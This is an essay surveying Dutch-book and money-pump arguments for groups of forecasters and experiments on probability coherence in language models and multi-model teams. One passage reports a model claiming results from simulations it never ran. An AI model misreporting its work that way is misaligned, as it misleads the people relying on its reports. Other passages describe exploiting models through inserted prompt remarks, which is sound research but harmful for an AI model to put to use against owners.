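Suppose the row player chooses Top because it expects Right, and the column player chooses Right because it expects Bottom. The observer offers each player side bets that compare its choice with its two alternatives. Each player expects to gain $2 from one bet and $7 from the other. When they play Top and Right, the row player wins the $9 it expected, but the column player guessed wrong and loses $12, so the observer keeps $3. She also makes $3 at every other corner of the table, $1 when only one player chooses an outer strategy, and nothing when they play Middle and Centre.

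Neither player has reasoned badly. Top is the best reply to Right, which is the best reply to Bottom, which is the best reply to Left, which is the best reply to Top, so each player can justify an outer strategy by expecting to outguess the other. They can do so even if it is common knowledge that neither would individually accept a sure loss. Nau and McCardle exclude the outer strategies only by adding that the players must not, as a *group*, give the observer a riskless profit.

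They prove that the jointly coherent outcomes are those with a positive probability in some correlated equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, a random process with known probabilities recommends a strategy to each player, and no player expects to gain by departing from it. The players could hold different priors about this process if only individual coherence were required, but joint coherence requires them to act as if they shared one. The common prior therefore follows from a standard for groups, and individual rationality doesn't imply it, even when everyone's rationality is common knowledge.

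Nau and McCardle defend that standard by arguing that "the identity of the player who accepts a particular gamble is unimportant" to the observer, as long as money can pass between her and the players. Her total profit is indeed the same whoever accepts each bet. But adding bets together required the Package Principle even for a single agent, and here no player has agreed to the package. They also argue that anyone can verify which bets people accept, while beliefs are private, and that economists already assume markets offer no riskless profits. In *Arbitrage, Rationality, and Equilibrium* (1991), Nau and McCardle hold that this assumption describes rationality at the level of the market, and that individuals appear to optimise because they have adapted to it. This position is consistent, but it no longer implies that any particular agent is at fault.

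Joint coherence does not always serve the players' combined interest either. In the example, the only jointly coherent outcome, Middle and Centre, pays the two players $6 in total, while every other outcome pays them $7. If nobody offers side bets, two players who split their winnings would do better with any other outcome.

### One budget or several

Whether anyone should mind the loss depends largely on who owns the accounts. If one company runs both the agent at 0.7 and the agent at 0.4, the company loses the 20 cents that the outsider gains, whatever probability it gives the event. Neither agent has made a mistake by its own standards, but the company has, because it let both agents trade with outsiders without first comparing their positions.

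If the agents work for separate owners, no single owner bears the whole 20-cent loss. Each owner can share its own agent's opinion and approve of the trade. In an intermediate case, the two owners put a fraction *s* of their results into a common pool and divide it equally. Each then expects 5(1 − *s*) cents from its own agent's trade and loses 10*s* cents through the pool. If they pool more than a third of their results, both owners would prefer that neither trade took place, even judging by their own agents' probabilities.

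In 1991, as Miller (2022) recounts in *Nonrational Belief Paradoxes as Byzantine Failures*, the philosopher David Christensen imagined a married couple with a joint bank account and different opinions about the weather. A bookie can drain the account by betting with each of them. Christensen denied that this exposes any irrationality in either spouse, since they may reasonably have different priors. He also argued that a bookie who exploits the difference between someone's opinions today and next year doesn't necessarily expose irrationality either.

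Miller finds no principled reason to treat the couple more leniently than a single incoherent agent. Miller compares all such cases to Byzantine failures, in which part of a computer system gives out wrong values and the rest cannot detect or correct them. Two friends who add up a restaurant bill and get different totals are in this position. If they split the difference, they assume that both made errors and that the errors cancel exactly, which is unlikely. A larger group can do better if few enough of its members are faulty. Computer scientists have proved that when *t* members may send conflicting messages to different members, and nobody can detect forgeries, the sound members can be sure of agreeing only if the group has at least 3*t* + 1 members.

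The comparison fits forecasts less well than it fits the bill. The bill has a correct total, which at least one friend got wrong, whereas two agents can have different priors without either having malfunctioned. The comparison still suggests that an owner should look for the fault in the lack of a procedure for settling disagreements before anyone bets on them.

### Gains that everyone expects

Even when the owners are separate, economists disagree about whether such bets do any good. They call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes someone better off and no one worse off, usually judged by people's own expectations. The trades at 65 and 45 cents meet that test because both agents and the outsider expect to gain.

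*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) argues that the test is less convincing when people's beliefs differ. Suppose Alice values an apple as much as two bananas, and Bob values a banana as much as two apples. Both gain if Alice gives Bob a banana for an apple. Now suppose Ann thinks there is a 2/3 chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, and Bill thinks the chance is 1/3. If they each bet a dollar on it, both expect to finish with $1.33. The two trades are mathematically the same, but Alice and Bob can't be wrong about which fruit they like, whereas Ann and Bill can't both be right about oil. The philosopher Philippe Mongin called agreement like Ann and Bill's "spurious unanimity", because they approve of the same trade for incompatible reasons.

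Gilboa and colleagues propose a stricter test. Everyone a change affects must prefer it, and there must be a single probability distribution under which they would all prefer it. Nobody has to hold that distribution. For example, Agnes thinks her start-up has a 90% chance of earning $10 million but won't risk the $1 million it needs. Barry thinks the chance is only 30%, but he cares only about expected money and would invest the million for half the profit. He expects to gain $0.8 million, and would expect even more at Agnes's probability. Their deal passes the test because it shares a risk and doesn't depend on their disagreement.

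The trades at 65 and 45 cents fail the test because the buyer gains on average only if the event's probability is above 0.65, and the seller only if it is below 0.45. If agents care only about expected money, every agreeable bet also fails, for the same reason that agents with a common prior never have an agreeable bet. An overseer could apply the test to a record of AI agents' trades without knowing their beliefs, because the test requires only the payoffs and the value that each agent places on money.

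The test assumes that a probability can be mistaken. Leonard Savage showed how to derive both probabilities and values from a person's choices, and some economists hold that neither means anything apart from those choices. On that view, Ann and Bill would differ in the same way as Alice and Bob. Gilboa and colleagues reply with Aumann's remark that people can sensibly ask experts about probabilities but not about what their own tastes should be. This seems right for AI forecasters, whose owners consult them because they hope the answers will be accurate.

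Still, an agent can hold a mistaken probability without reasoning badly. Gilboa and colleagues assume that all their agents satisfy Savage's standards of rationality, and their test doesn't identify which of them is wrong. They also allow that all the agents may be wrong, which is why the distribution that justifies a trade may lie outside the range of the agents' own beliefs. In a later paper, *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, Gilboa and Samuelson argue that the test may be too narrow for non-Bayesian agents, which don't work with a single probability distribution.

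### Priors without an earlier stage

If Ann and Bill can't both be right, perhaps rational agents with the same information should have the same beliefs. Aumann defended that view in 1998 against the economist Faruk Gul, who did not accept that rationality requires a common prior. They disagreed partly about what a prior could mean if no one had ever held it.

Hellman and Pintér distinguish two situations that the same mathematics describes. In one, the agents started out without their private information, and someone could have discovered their priors by offering them bets at that time. In the other, the agents have only their current beliefs, including beliefs about one another's beliefs. The earlier stage is then at most a fiction, and a prior is a tool for checking whether those beliefs are consistent.

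AI agents can be in either situation. Suppose two copies of a model read different confidential files and then make forecasts. The earlier stage is real, because a developer can ask the model for its probabilities before it reads either file. Now suppose that models from two companies read the same file and still disagree. Before training, neither network had any opinion about the election or the weather, so they could never have held a common prior and then learned different things. It is hard to call the lack of a common prior an error in their reasoning. In both cases, the outsider's bets depend only on the agents' current probabilities.

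### Where the differences come from

The economist Robin Hanson argues for common priors without assuming that agents ever shared one. In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006), he asks what an agent should believe about how it came to have its prior. Suppose two astronomers have seen the same data, but one thinks the universe is probably infinite and the other thinks it is probably finite. If they attribute their disagreement to different priors, each must also have some view of why nature gave them those priors.

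Hanson represents this view with a "pre-prior", a distribution over both the facts and the priors that everyone might have received. An agent is "pre-rational" if its actual prior is what it would get by conditioning its pre-prior on the assignment of priors. If *qᵢ* is agent *i*'s pre-prior and *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ are the agents' priors, the condition for any event *E* is

*qᵢ*(*E* | *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ) = *pᵢ*(*E*).

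The right-hand side contains only agent *i*'s own prior, so once the agent has taken that prior into account, the other agents' priors give it no further information about *E*. The agent must also believe that it would have received a different prior for *E* only if the chance of *E* had really been different. Each astronomer must therefore think that their own prior tracks the size of the universe, and that the other astronomer's prior does so only to the extent that it varies with their own.

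Most explanations of where opinions come from don't support such a belief. If siblings inherit optimism or pessimism by chance, the optimist did not get the gene *because* optimism was justified. Hanson concludes that people who agree enough about the origins of their priors must have the same priors.

Suppose two models read the same evidence and give an event probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4. Suppose also that the first model believes chance events in training, such as the random numbers that set a network's starting weights, could just as easily have swapped the two probabilities, without the event being any more or less likely. Hanson's condition would then require the first model's probability to be both 0.7 and 0.4, so it must either change its probability or claim that its training tracked the truth better than the other model's. It could sometimes defend that claim, for instance if its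 developers used more accurate data. But Hanson would count better data as a difference in information, which doesn't justify different priors.

Critics question whether any agent has to meet this condition. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, by Abram Demski, discusses an example from Wei Dai in which a programmer tosses a coin to decide whether a robot will give heads a probability of 2/3 or 1/3 on later tosses. A robot that received 2/3 can know how its probability was chosen and still give heads 2/3 on later tosses, whatever the programmer's coin showed, without breaking any law of probability. To be pre-rational, however, it would have to believe that the programmer's coin was correlated with the later ones, which it knows is false. Dai complained that Hanson doesn't say what such a robot should do. Hanson replied to Demski's post that he was proposing one more constraint on rationality,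 and that a complete procedure for becoming rational is too much to ask for at once.

Demski shares the intuition that something is wrong with the robot. If cosmic rays sometimes altered an agent's memory, a well-designed agent would discount any belief that it traced to a cosmic ray. But Demski doubts that a rule about pre-priors can motivate an agent that has no pre-prior. Pre-rationality also seems too strong in some cases. An agent may reasonably think that a careless programmer would have given it a bad prior, but pre-rationality requires it to regard that prior as correct in the case where the programmer was careless.

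An agent that accepts Hanson's argument still doesn't learn which prior to adopt. For inherited traits, Hanson allows a prior to depend on the average for the species. A model could move its prior towards the average of other training runs by the same company, or of all companies' models, and these averages may differ. If they do, two models that chose different reference groups would still have different priors, which an outsider could exploit. Hanson's argument therefore makes some disagreements between models look arbitrary, but it doesn't establish that the models must share a prior.

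### Refusing the bets

Agents can also protect the group, without settling any of this, by refusing some of the bets. An agent that refuses every bet can neither lose nor make money, and an agent whose job is to buy supplies or commit a budget cannot refuse everything. Refusing only when the group might lose is no easier, because the third agent would then have to refuse even its bet on gravity when it is grouped with the agents that are certain of heads and of tails.

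A more selective defence is to leave a gap between buying and selling prices. Each agent could, for example, buy only at a fixed margin below its probability and sell only at the same margin above it. The margin needed to remove the outsider's sure profit varies from case to case.

| Agents | Sure profit with no margin | Margin that removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents at 0.7 and 0.4 | $0.30 | 15 cents |
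| The three agents forecasting Adams and Baker | $0.10 | 3.3 cents |
| Three agents forecasting pairs of judges at 0.9 | $0.70 | 23.3 cents |
| Nine agents forecasting neighbouring judges at 0.9 | $0.10 | 1.1 cents |

Nau and McCardle's theory doesn't assume that an agent has one exact price, and the same mathematics applies here. The group is safe from a sure loss when a single distribution fits between every agent's buying and selling prices. With a 15-cent margin, the agent at 0.7 has a range from 0.55 to 0.85 and the agent at 0.4 has a range from 0.25 to 0.55, so the two ranges meet at 0.55. But the margin also makes agents refuse good offers. The agent at 0.7 would refuse a ticket at 60 cents, even though it expects to gain ten cents from it.

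The remaining defence is to treat the offer itself as evidence, as the hat players should have done when the outsider chose one of them to sell. Suppose an agent that assigns a probability of 0.7 learns that a colleague assigns 0.4. If it thinks the colleague may know something it doesn't, it can expect to do better by moving some of the way towards 0.4. By its own figures, any bet at the colleague's probability would lose money, but that is a reason to stay at 0.7 only if it thinks the colleague knows nothing it doesn't.

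Suppose that each of the two agents moves a fraction *w* of the distance towards the other's probability. Once *w* exceeds one sixth, the first agent will no longer buy at 65 cents and the second will no longer sell at 45. The outsider can still profit by offering better prices, because a gap of 0.3(1 − 2*w*) remains until both agents reach 0.55. At *w* = 1/4, they stand at 0.625 and 0.475, and the outsider can make up to 15 cents. How far an agent should move depends on how reliable it thinks the other one is. An agent paired with the one that is certain of heads would have no reason to move, and the outsider could still exploit the pair.

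## Experiments on single models: is each agent coherent to begin with?

The arguments so far have been about whether an outsider can exploit a group when each agent is coherent. But if a single language model states incoherent probabilities, the outsider doesn't need a group. Experiments show that models often do, and that how coherent their answers are depends heavily on whether they answer related questions in one conversation or in several.

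The largest of these experiments is in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, where Andrews and Sarkar (2026) collected 365,100 forecasts about share prices from 15 models. They picked 50 trading days in late 2025 and two stocks for each day, which gave 100 "stock-days". For each stock-day, the model saw the stock's last 60 daily returns, usually without the company's name, and forecast the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges: a fall of more than one standard deviation, a smaller fall, a smaller rise, and a rise of one standard deviation or more. Combining these ranges gives 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain, such as "a smaller fall or a smaller rise". In the basic set-up, the model answered a question about each event in a separate session and could not see its other answers.

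### Computing the bet

Andrews and Sarkar used a linear program to find the best Dutch book against each set of answers. Let *p*ᵢ be the model's probability for event *i*, and let *M*ᵢⱼ be 1 if that event happens when the return falls in range *j*, and 0 if not. The outsider buys *b*ᵢ one-dollar tickets on event *i*, with negative numbers for tickets it sells. The program chooses the *b*ᵢ to maximise the outsider's profit in its worst outcome, which is the smallest value over *j* of

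Σᵢ *b*ᵢ(*M*ᵢⱼ − *p*ᵢ).

The sizes of the bets, ignoring their signs, may sum to at most one ticket.

In one case, a model assigned a probability of 0.4000 to a smaller fall, 0.3833 to a smaller rise, and 0.8167 to "one or the other", although the first two sum to only 0.7833. The outsider buys a third of a ticket on each of the first two events for 26.11 cents in total, and sells a third of a ticket on the combined event for 27.22 cents. The payouts cancel whatever the stock does, so the outsider keeps 1.11 cents.

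The program's dual finds the coherent probabilities nearest to the model's answers, measuring distance by the largest change to any single answer. Here, raising the first two probabilities by 0.0111 and lowering the third by 0.0111 makes them coherent. The two programs always give the same number, so the outsider's profit per ticket is also the smallest margin by which the model would have to buy below and sell above its stated probabilities to be protected, like the 15 cents that protected the agents at 0.7 and 0.4.

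### From a fifth of a cent to twenty cents

The most coherent model was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The guaranteed profit against it averaged 0.002, or a fifth of a cent per one-dollar ticket. The profit was at least a tenth of a cent on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least a cent on six. Rounding can't explain these figures, because the models answered to four decimal places and rounding at that precision could account for at most 0.005 cents. The least coherent model was Mistral Small 3.2, against which the profit averaged 0.199, or about 20 cents. The other models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, fell in between.

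The models differed much less in accuracy. Their Brier scores, which average the squared difference between forecast and outcome, ranged from 0.197 to 0.216. More coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91, although one doesn't guarantee the other.

Nobody placed these bets. Andrews and Sarkar use the profits to measure incoherence, and an outsider who tried to collect them would face trading costs. A fee of one cent per ticket would wipe out the average profit against GPT-OSS-120B but leave about 19 cents against Mistral Small 3.2. The profits also depend on the models trading at the probabilities they state, which they may not. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites experiments by Yamin and colleagues in which models' stated probabilities did not fully explain their choices.

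### Linked questions and stray remarks

Questions that connect two stocks made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent. Andrews and Sarkar asked it about each stock separately and then about the 16 combinations of the two stocks' ranges. Adding the combinations raised the outsider's average guaranteed profit by 0.24 cents per ticket. Part of the increase could be automatic, because each extra question gives the outsider another ticket to trade and can never reduce its best profit.

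Andrews and Sarkar therefore also compared sets with the same number of questions. Every set had four questions about one stock and four about combinations of both stocks. In the "linked" sets, the four combinations together made up one of the single-stock events, so their probabilities had to sum to that event's probability. In the "dispersed" sets, the combinations were parts of different events. The guaranteed profit was about 0.10 cents higher for the linked sets, and 0.21 cents higher in a similar comparison of two days for one stock. Logical links therefore add to incoherence, as Kotawala's theorem about teams would suggest, though only slightly for this model.

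Irrelevant remarks had a larger effect, in some cases raising the profit about tenfold. Andrews and Sarkar added a note from the person requesting the forecast, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way" or "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way". Both made the model less coherent. The model was least coherent when the person expressed optimism about the stock, and when they said they knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of about 70%.

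A suggested number could do this because the same note accompanied every question, including questions about opposite events. Suppose a model would have given a rise and a fall 0.50 each, but the note's suggestion of 70% moves both up to 0.55. An outsider can then sell half a ticket on each and make five cents. An outsider who can insert a sentence into the prompt could create this opportunity, though that takes more access than offering bets.

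Useful information did not always make the model more coherent either. Showing it how often past returns had fallen in each range helped, but showing it a news headline about the company made it less coherent, as did telling it to start from the past frequencies. Random variation was not the main cause of the incoherence. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer all five times to 95% of the questions, so averaging its answers removed little of the incoherence.

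### One model in many sessions

When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B all 14 questions in a single query, almost all the incoherence disappeared. The rest was about as large as rounding would produce.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar contrast with other models and questions. They built 30 scenarios, ten for each of three rules, from forecasting questions about politics, economics, technology and society. The first rule is that two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability. The second is that the probabilities of a set of outcomes must sum to one if exactly one of them will occur. The third is that an event can't be more probable than one it implies, so a film can't be more likely to be rated at least 95% than at least 90%.

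The models were Gemini-2.5-Pro, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen-2.5-32B. When each question was asked in a separate chat, almost every combination of model and rule produced violations in more than half the scenarios. When the questions were asked in one dialogue, violations fell for all three models, to 10% for Gemini and one scenario in 30 for Gemma. These counts do not measure how much an outsider could earn, and ten scenarios per rule is a small sample.

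Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules but have no lasting set of beliefs shared across conversations. A model that can see its earlier answers may just calculate the next one from them. Two conversations that start from different numbers could then each be coherent but exploitable together, like the agents at 0.7 and 0.4.

Copies of one model can therefore behave like a group without a shared distribution. Fourteen sessions that each answer one question resemble Kotawala's single-question specialists, and none of them can be incoherent on its own. The Dutch books that Andrews and Sarkar computed are bets against one model, but they are also bets against a group of coherent sessions. Different information can't explain the inconsistency between sessions, because every session in the basic set-up saw the same 60 returns.

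Whether each agent is coherent thus depends on what counts as an agent. If an agent is a set of weights, the numbers a model learns in training, all 15 models in the stock experiment were incoherent. If an agent is a set of weights in a particular session, the stronger models come close to being coherent on the questions tested. Under either definition, a company that lets many sessions trade on its account bears the loss.

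Even the session may be too broad a unit to test for coherence if the model plays several roles in it. Andrews recommends giving a model one role, such as weather forecaster, for each batch of questions, because it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) describes a similar division in research on models' values, where some researchers treat a model as one entity with stable values and others test whether those values stay the same when the set-up changes.

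### Why the wording changes the price

Training gives one reason to expect a language model's answers to differ between sessions. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) gives the example of a training corpus in which half the text comes from an author who asserts a claim and half from an author who denies it. If a text's style identifies its author 70% of the time, a model that predicts this corpus perfectly will affirm the claim with probability 0.7 when a question is in the first author's style and 0.3 when it is in the second's. An outsider who asks in both styles can trade on the difference, which is 40 cents on a $1 bet.

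Both answers correctly predict what the text would say next. They become a problem only when someone uses them as probabilities that the claim is true, since the asker's style is not evidence for or against the claim. More data or a larger model would not make the two answers agree, because this kind of training never compares a model's answers to the same question in two contexts.

Dragonevskiy also asked four small models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, the same questions in Russian as yes-or-no and in English as true-or-false. The average sure profit from trading between the two versions ranged from about 2 to 15 cents per ticket. It was highest for the smallest model but did not fall steadily with size. The 7-billion-parameter model was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities and people's ages, but very incoherent about which mountain was higher or which river was longer.

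Within a single format, the median profit over most of the logical relations was below 2.5 cents for every model. The larger models achieved this by giving extreme probabilities, which can satisfy many of the relations without being right. The 7-billion-parameter model gave probabilities close to 0 or 1 on almost everything, including questions about fictional people and places, where it had no basis for certainty.

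### Updating on new evidence

Filbry and colleagues also tested whether models update correctly, since bets spread over time can exploit an agent that updates incorrectly. In one test, they gave the model all the relevant probabilities for invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments, so they could compare its answer with the correct posterior. In another, the model played a guessing game about animals, and they checked whether its conclusions followed from its own judgments of the evidence.

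The models updated badly without a reasoning mode, which lets a model work through a problem before it answers. By the end, they gave the true answer at least 30 percentage points less probability on average than an agent using Bayes' rule. Reasoning removed nearly all the error in the simpler protein worlds and kept the best model mostly consistent in the guessing game for up to ten pieces of evidence.

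In harder worlds, where the posterior had no exact formula, Gemini-2.5-Pro identified the need for a simulation but then reported results from simulations it had not run. Once it could run code, it came close to the correct posterior. Filbry and colleagues recommend that AI systems for science keep an explicit record of their beliefs across conversations. Such a record could also address the differences between sessions if every session used it.

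### Tests for money pumps

The evidence that current models are vulnerable to money pumps is weaker. Andrews writes that Alina Chadwick, Anson Kahng and Jens Kipper pointed out in 2025 that language models are open to Dutch books because their probabilities are incoherent, and to money pumps because their preferences are cyclic. The three proposed correcting a model's outputs after it produces them. Later experiments have mostly measured how common the cycles are.

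Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios with stated returns and risks. When a model preferred one portfolio to a second and the second to a third, they checked whether it also preferred the first to the third. On a scale where 1 means no cycles, Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857 and the others all scored above 0.95, including four that scored 1.000. The rankings were mostly consistent even though each question went to a separate session, a condition that makes models' probabilities incoherent. One reason may be that a ranking only has to put two options in the right order, whereas a Dutch book can exploit a difference of a few cents.

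These scores may be too favourable, because Buchanan and Foster presented each pair in both orders. This cancelled out many models' tendency to favour an option for its position in the list, whereas an outsider could choose the order that suited it. Buchanan and Foster consider the bias harmless because it decides the choice only when the portfolios are identical. But they also report that choices become unstable near indifference, and a money pump charges small fees for swaps between nearly equal options. No one has tested whether an outsider could exploit the bias.

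In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) required 20 models to start on whichever task they picked, so that the choices had consequences. They estimated how often preferences among three options formed a cycle. Choosing at random between each pair would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. More capable models produced fewer cycles. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) varied the details of statements to check whether models' preferences changed in a consistent direction, and found the preferences "substantially less coherent than earlier work suggests".

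Reasoning seems to help with preferences too. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested four standard axioms of rational choice, including the one that forbids cyclic preferences, and found that models satisfied them more often when they reasoned first. But a prompt could still change the preferences. A small Qwen model almost never gambled when prompted to feel fear, and it took more gambles when prompted to feel anger, including some that lost money on average.

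An outsider who controlled the prompt might turn this into a money pump. Suppose the angry model pays $12 for a 10% chance of $100, and the fearful model then sells that chance for $5. The model's owner has lost $7 for certain, although the model's preferences might contain no cycle in either mood. Tak and colleagues did not try such trades, and neither Buchanan and Foster nor Wang and colleagues charged a model for a sequence of swaps.

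### Training for coherence

Andrews proposes using the guaranteed profit as a penalty in training. The penalty can be computed without knowing what happened, because it depends only on the model's answers and the logical relations between the questions. *Revealed Rationality* stresses that the penalty can't replace other training signals, since a model can satisfy every axiom and still have terrible beliefs and goals.

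Dragonevskiy's experiments show what can happen without those other signals. Dragonevskiy trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters both to answer factual questions and to reduce the profit of a betting adversary. The adversary bet on statements and their negations, and on different prices for the same statement in Russian and English. Incoherence on negations fell by about 99%, but half the training runs ended badly. In some, the model gave everything a probability of 0.5. In others, it gave extreme probabilities that were consistent with each other but had little connection with the truth.

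A second experiment added a penalty for inaccurate probabilities on statements whose truth was known. Eight of ten runs then met the stability standard that Dragonevskiy had set in advance.

| | Before training | Trained on facts only | Trained with the adversary and the accuracy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure profit on negations (median) | 23.7 cents | 28.2 cents | 0.15 cents |
| Sure profit between languages (mean) | 9.7 cents | 11.6 cents | 4.1 cents |
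| Accuracy on new facts | 55% | 83% | 85% |

The accuracy penalty alone cut the profit on negations by more than half but did not reduce the difference between languages, so the reduction in that difference came from the adversary. The method was less reliable on a model with 7 billion parameters, where accuracy fell to about chance in one of four runs.

Dragonevskiy also replaced the fixed adversary with a small neural network that had to learn which bets were profitable. Its options were four real Dutch books and four decoys, and its only inputs were prices and simple features of the wording. By the end of training, it put 75% of its budget on the real Dutch books. This is some evidence that an outsider could automate the search, though Dragonevskiy had prepared the short list of bets.

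Training for accuracy can improve coherence without targeting it, but not evenly. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to forecast events, with rewards based on the outcomes. The model's measured exposure to arbitrage fell by 15% overall and by 75% for questions joined by "and", but rose by 46% for statements and their negations.

Training can also change a model's preferences. Buchanan and Foster trained two versions of a Llama model towards chosen levels of risk aversion, and both came close to their targets. Both versions treated identical portfolios more evenly than the original had. But the cautious version scored slightly lower on the test for cycles, at 0.958 against 0.994.

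GPT-OSS-120B succeeded when it saw all 14 questions, so Andrews and Sarkar suggest that developers reward a model for a whole set of related answers at once, so that it learns to consider the other questions even when it faces only one. This could make a model's answers consistent across separate sessions. It would not make two models from different companies consistent with each other, because a penalty based only on a model's own answers does not train it to match the other model's.

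## Experiments on teams of separately trained models

Companies train their models independently, so nothing ensures that the models' probabilities are consistent with one another when a team divides linked questions among them. Kotawala measured how often they were inconsistent in a team of Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano from OpenAI, and Llama 3.3 70B from Meta. Each model gave a probability for every question eight times, and Kotawala averaged its eight answers to each question.

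### Dividing linked questions among four models

The questions came in 469 linked sets of four kinds: negations (a statement and its opposite), conjunctions ("and"), disjunctions ("or") and partitions (lists of outcomes of which exactly one will occur). The partitions came from Polymarket, a prediction market, and the other sets came from an existing collection of consistency tests for forecasters.

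Kotawala first replaced each model's answers to a whole set of questions with the nearest coherent ones, then built a team forecast by taking the answer to each question from one of the four models, chosen at random for that question. Repeating this four times for each set gave 1,876 team forecasts. Any residual (the distance from a team forecast to the nearest coherent list of answers) could come only from combining the models.

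| Link between the questions | Team forecasts | Residual above zero |
|---|---|---|
| Partition | 268 | 94% |
| Negation | 536 | 66% |
| Disjunction | 536 | 43% |
| Conjunction | 536 | 33% |

The figure for negations understates how often different models conflict, because a quarter of the draws give both questions to the same model, and then the residual has to be zero. When the draw split the pair between two models, they conflicted almost nine times in ten. A team can more easily be coherent by chance on conjunctions and disjunctions. If it gives two events probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, any probability from 0.5 to 0.7 for both happening is coherent, whereas the probabilities of an event and its negation must sum to exactly one.

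Most of the conflicts were small. The mean residual ranged from 0.058 for conjunctions to 0.118 for partitions. The bound that links the residual to the outsider's profit implies that an outsider trading at most one $1 ticket per question could guarantee an average profit of no more than about 14 cents per set.

Kotawala also derived a formula that predicts the residual from the models' disagreements. For a negation or a partition with *m* questions, the residual is usually the amount by which the probabilities miss a total of one, divided by √*m*. If each question is assigned to a model at random, the average squared residual equals the variance of the models' answers to each question, summed over the questions and divided by *m*. Suppose two models give an event probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4, and its negation 0.3 and 0.6. Half of the random assignments give both questions to the same model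 and leave no residual. The others produce totals of 1.3 or 0.7 and a residual of 0.21. The average squared residual is 0.0225, which is half the sum of the two variances. Across the real sets, the predictions came within 7% of the observed values for every link except conjunctions, where the observed value was 17% lower. The models' disagreements can therefore be used to estimate how incoherent a team will be before any questions are assigned.

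### Four forecasts that sum to 2.50

In a separate simulation of 100 partitions, each model saw only a question about its own outcome, without the alternatives. The worst result concerned whether the largest stock-market listing by a US AI startup in 2026 would come from an infrastructure company, a model developer, an application maker or another kind of company. The four models gave their outcomes probabilities of 0.39, 0.73, 0.67 and 0.71, which sum to 2.50.

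An outsider who sells the team a $1 ticket on each outcome at these prices collects $2.50. Exactly one ticket pays, so the team gets back $1 and loses $1.50 whichever company has the largest listing. The residual is 0.75, and with four questions the bound on the sure profit is 2 × 0.75, or $1.50, which is what the outsider makes.

The residual was above zero for all 100 partitions, and in most of them the probabilities summed to more than one. Some of the largest totals, around two, were for questions about which company's model would lead a benchmark at the end of the year. The smallest residual was for a question about the setting of the novel that would win the Pulitzer Prize, where the models' probabilities were 0.72, 0.25 and 0.03. Kotawala suggests that isolated answers fit together when only two outcomes are realistic or when the training data point strongly to two of them.

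These totals do not show what separate training contributes. The prompts did not reveal the competing outcomes, and one model answering four such questions in separate sessions might overestimate each probability in the same way. Andrews and Sarkar found this kind of incoherence across separate sessions of the same model.

### One model in all four roles

To isolate the effect of mixing models, Kotawala ran Claude Haiku 4.5 four times and treated the runs as four specialists. The original runs used a temperature of 0.7, which makes word choice partly random. Another control used a temperature of zero, at which a model always picks the most likely next word.

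| Link | Four models | One model, temperature 0.7 | One model, temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.114 | 0.025 | 0.096 |
| Conjunction | 0.054 | 0.019 | 0.023 |
| Disjunction | 0.072 | 0.040 | 0.074 |
| Partition | 0.098 | 0.058 | 0.025 |

At the original temperature, the mean residual was 1.7 to 4.5 times as large with mixed models as with one model in all the roles, and the effect was largest for negations. Part of that increase may reflect differences in ability, since the four models were not equally accurate and only one of them served as the control.

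The results at temperature zero are harder to interpret. Four identical runs would give identical answers, so they would leave no residual after the correction to the nearest coherent list. Yet the residual rose almost to the mixed team's level on negations and reached it on disjunctions. Kotawala concludes that random sampling does not explain the incoherence, and attributes the differences between runs to small variations in how the provider's computers process requests in batches. But the runs must have differed considerably to leave residuals this large. The range of 1.7 to 4.5 is therefore only a rough estimate of what separate training adds.

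The conflicts were smaller but no less frequent when Kotawala repeated the partition experiment with more capable models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick). The residual was above zero for 97.8% of the team forecasts, compared with 94% for the original team, but its mean fell from 0.118 to 0.072. For a partition with four outcomes, these means correspond to probabilities whose sum differs from 1 by about 0.24 and 0.14. GPT-5.5 ran with its reasoning mode off. A team that uses reasoning might do better, since reasoning made single models more consistent in the experiments by Filbry and colleagues.

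### What the incoherence cost

Kotawala then compared the team's original forecasts with the nearest coherent ones on 1,770 bets with known outcomes. In the basic comparison, a bettor divides a stake among the statements in proportion to their probabilities. On the 1,252 bets where exactly one statement was true, a bettor using the coherent forecasts would have staked about 18% more on that statement (a geometric average, equal to 0.168 nats, or units of natural logarithm). The paper's headline gain is lower, at 0.115 nats, because it averages over all 1,770 bets and counts the other 518 as zero.

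When the bettor corrected the probabilities itself, using either of two betting rules, this gain fell from 0.168 to 0.006 nats on the same 1,252 bets. The remaining gain is less than 1% of the stake on the true statement, and the 95% confidence intervals included zero. For the team of more capable models, even proportional betting gave no clear result. The gain on the 162 bets with exactly one true outcome was 0.107 nats, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.36.

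Nobody extracted this money, because the experiment had no adversary who chose bets against the team. The proportional bettor also could not have suffered the sure loss in the startup example. It would have divided the team's four probabilities by 2.50 and spent one stake, whereas the exploited team buys every ticket at full price. The experiment measures how much the bettor loses by putting too little on the outcome that happens.

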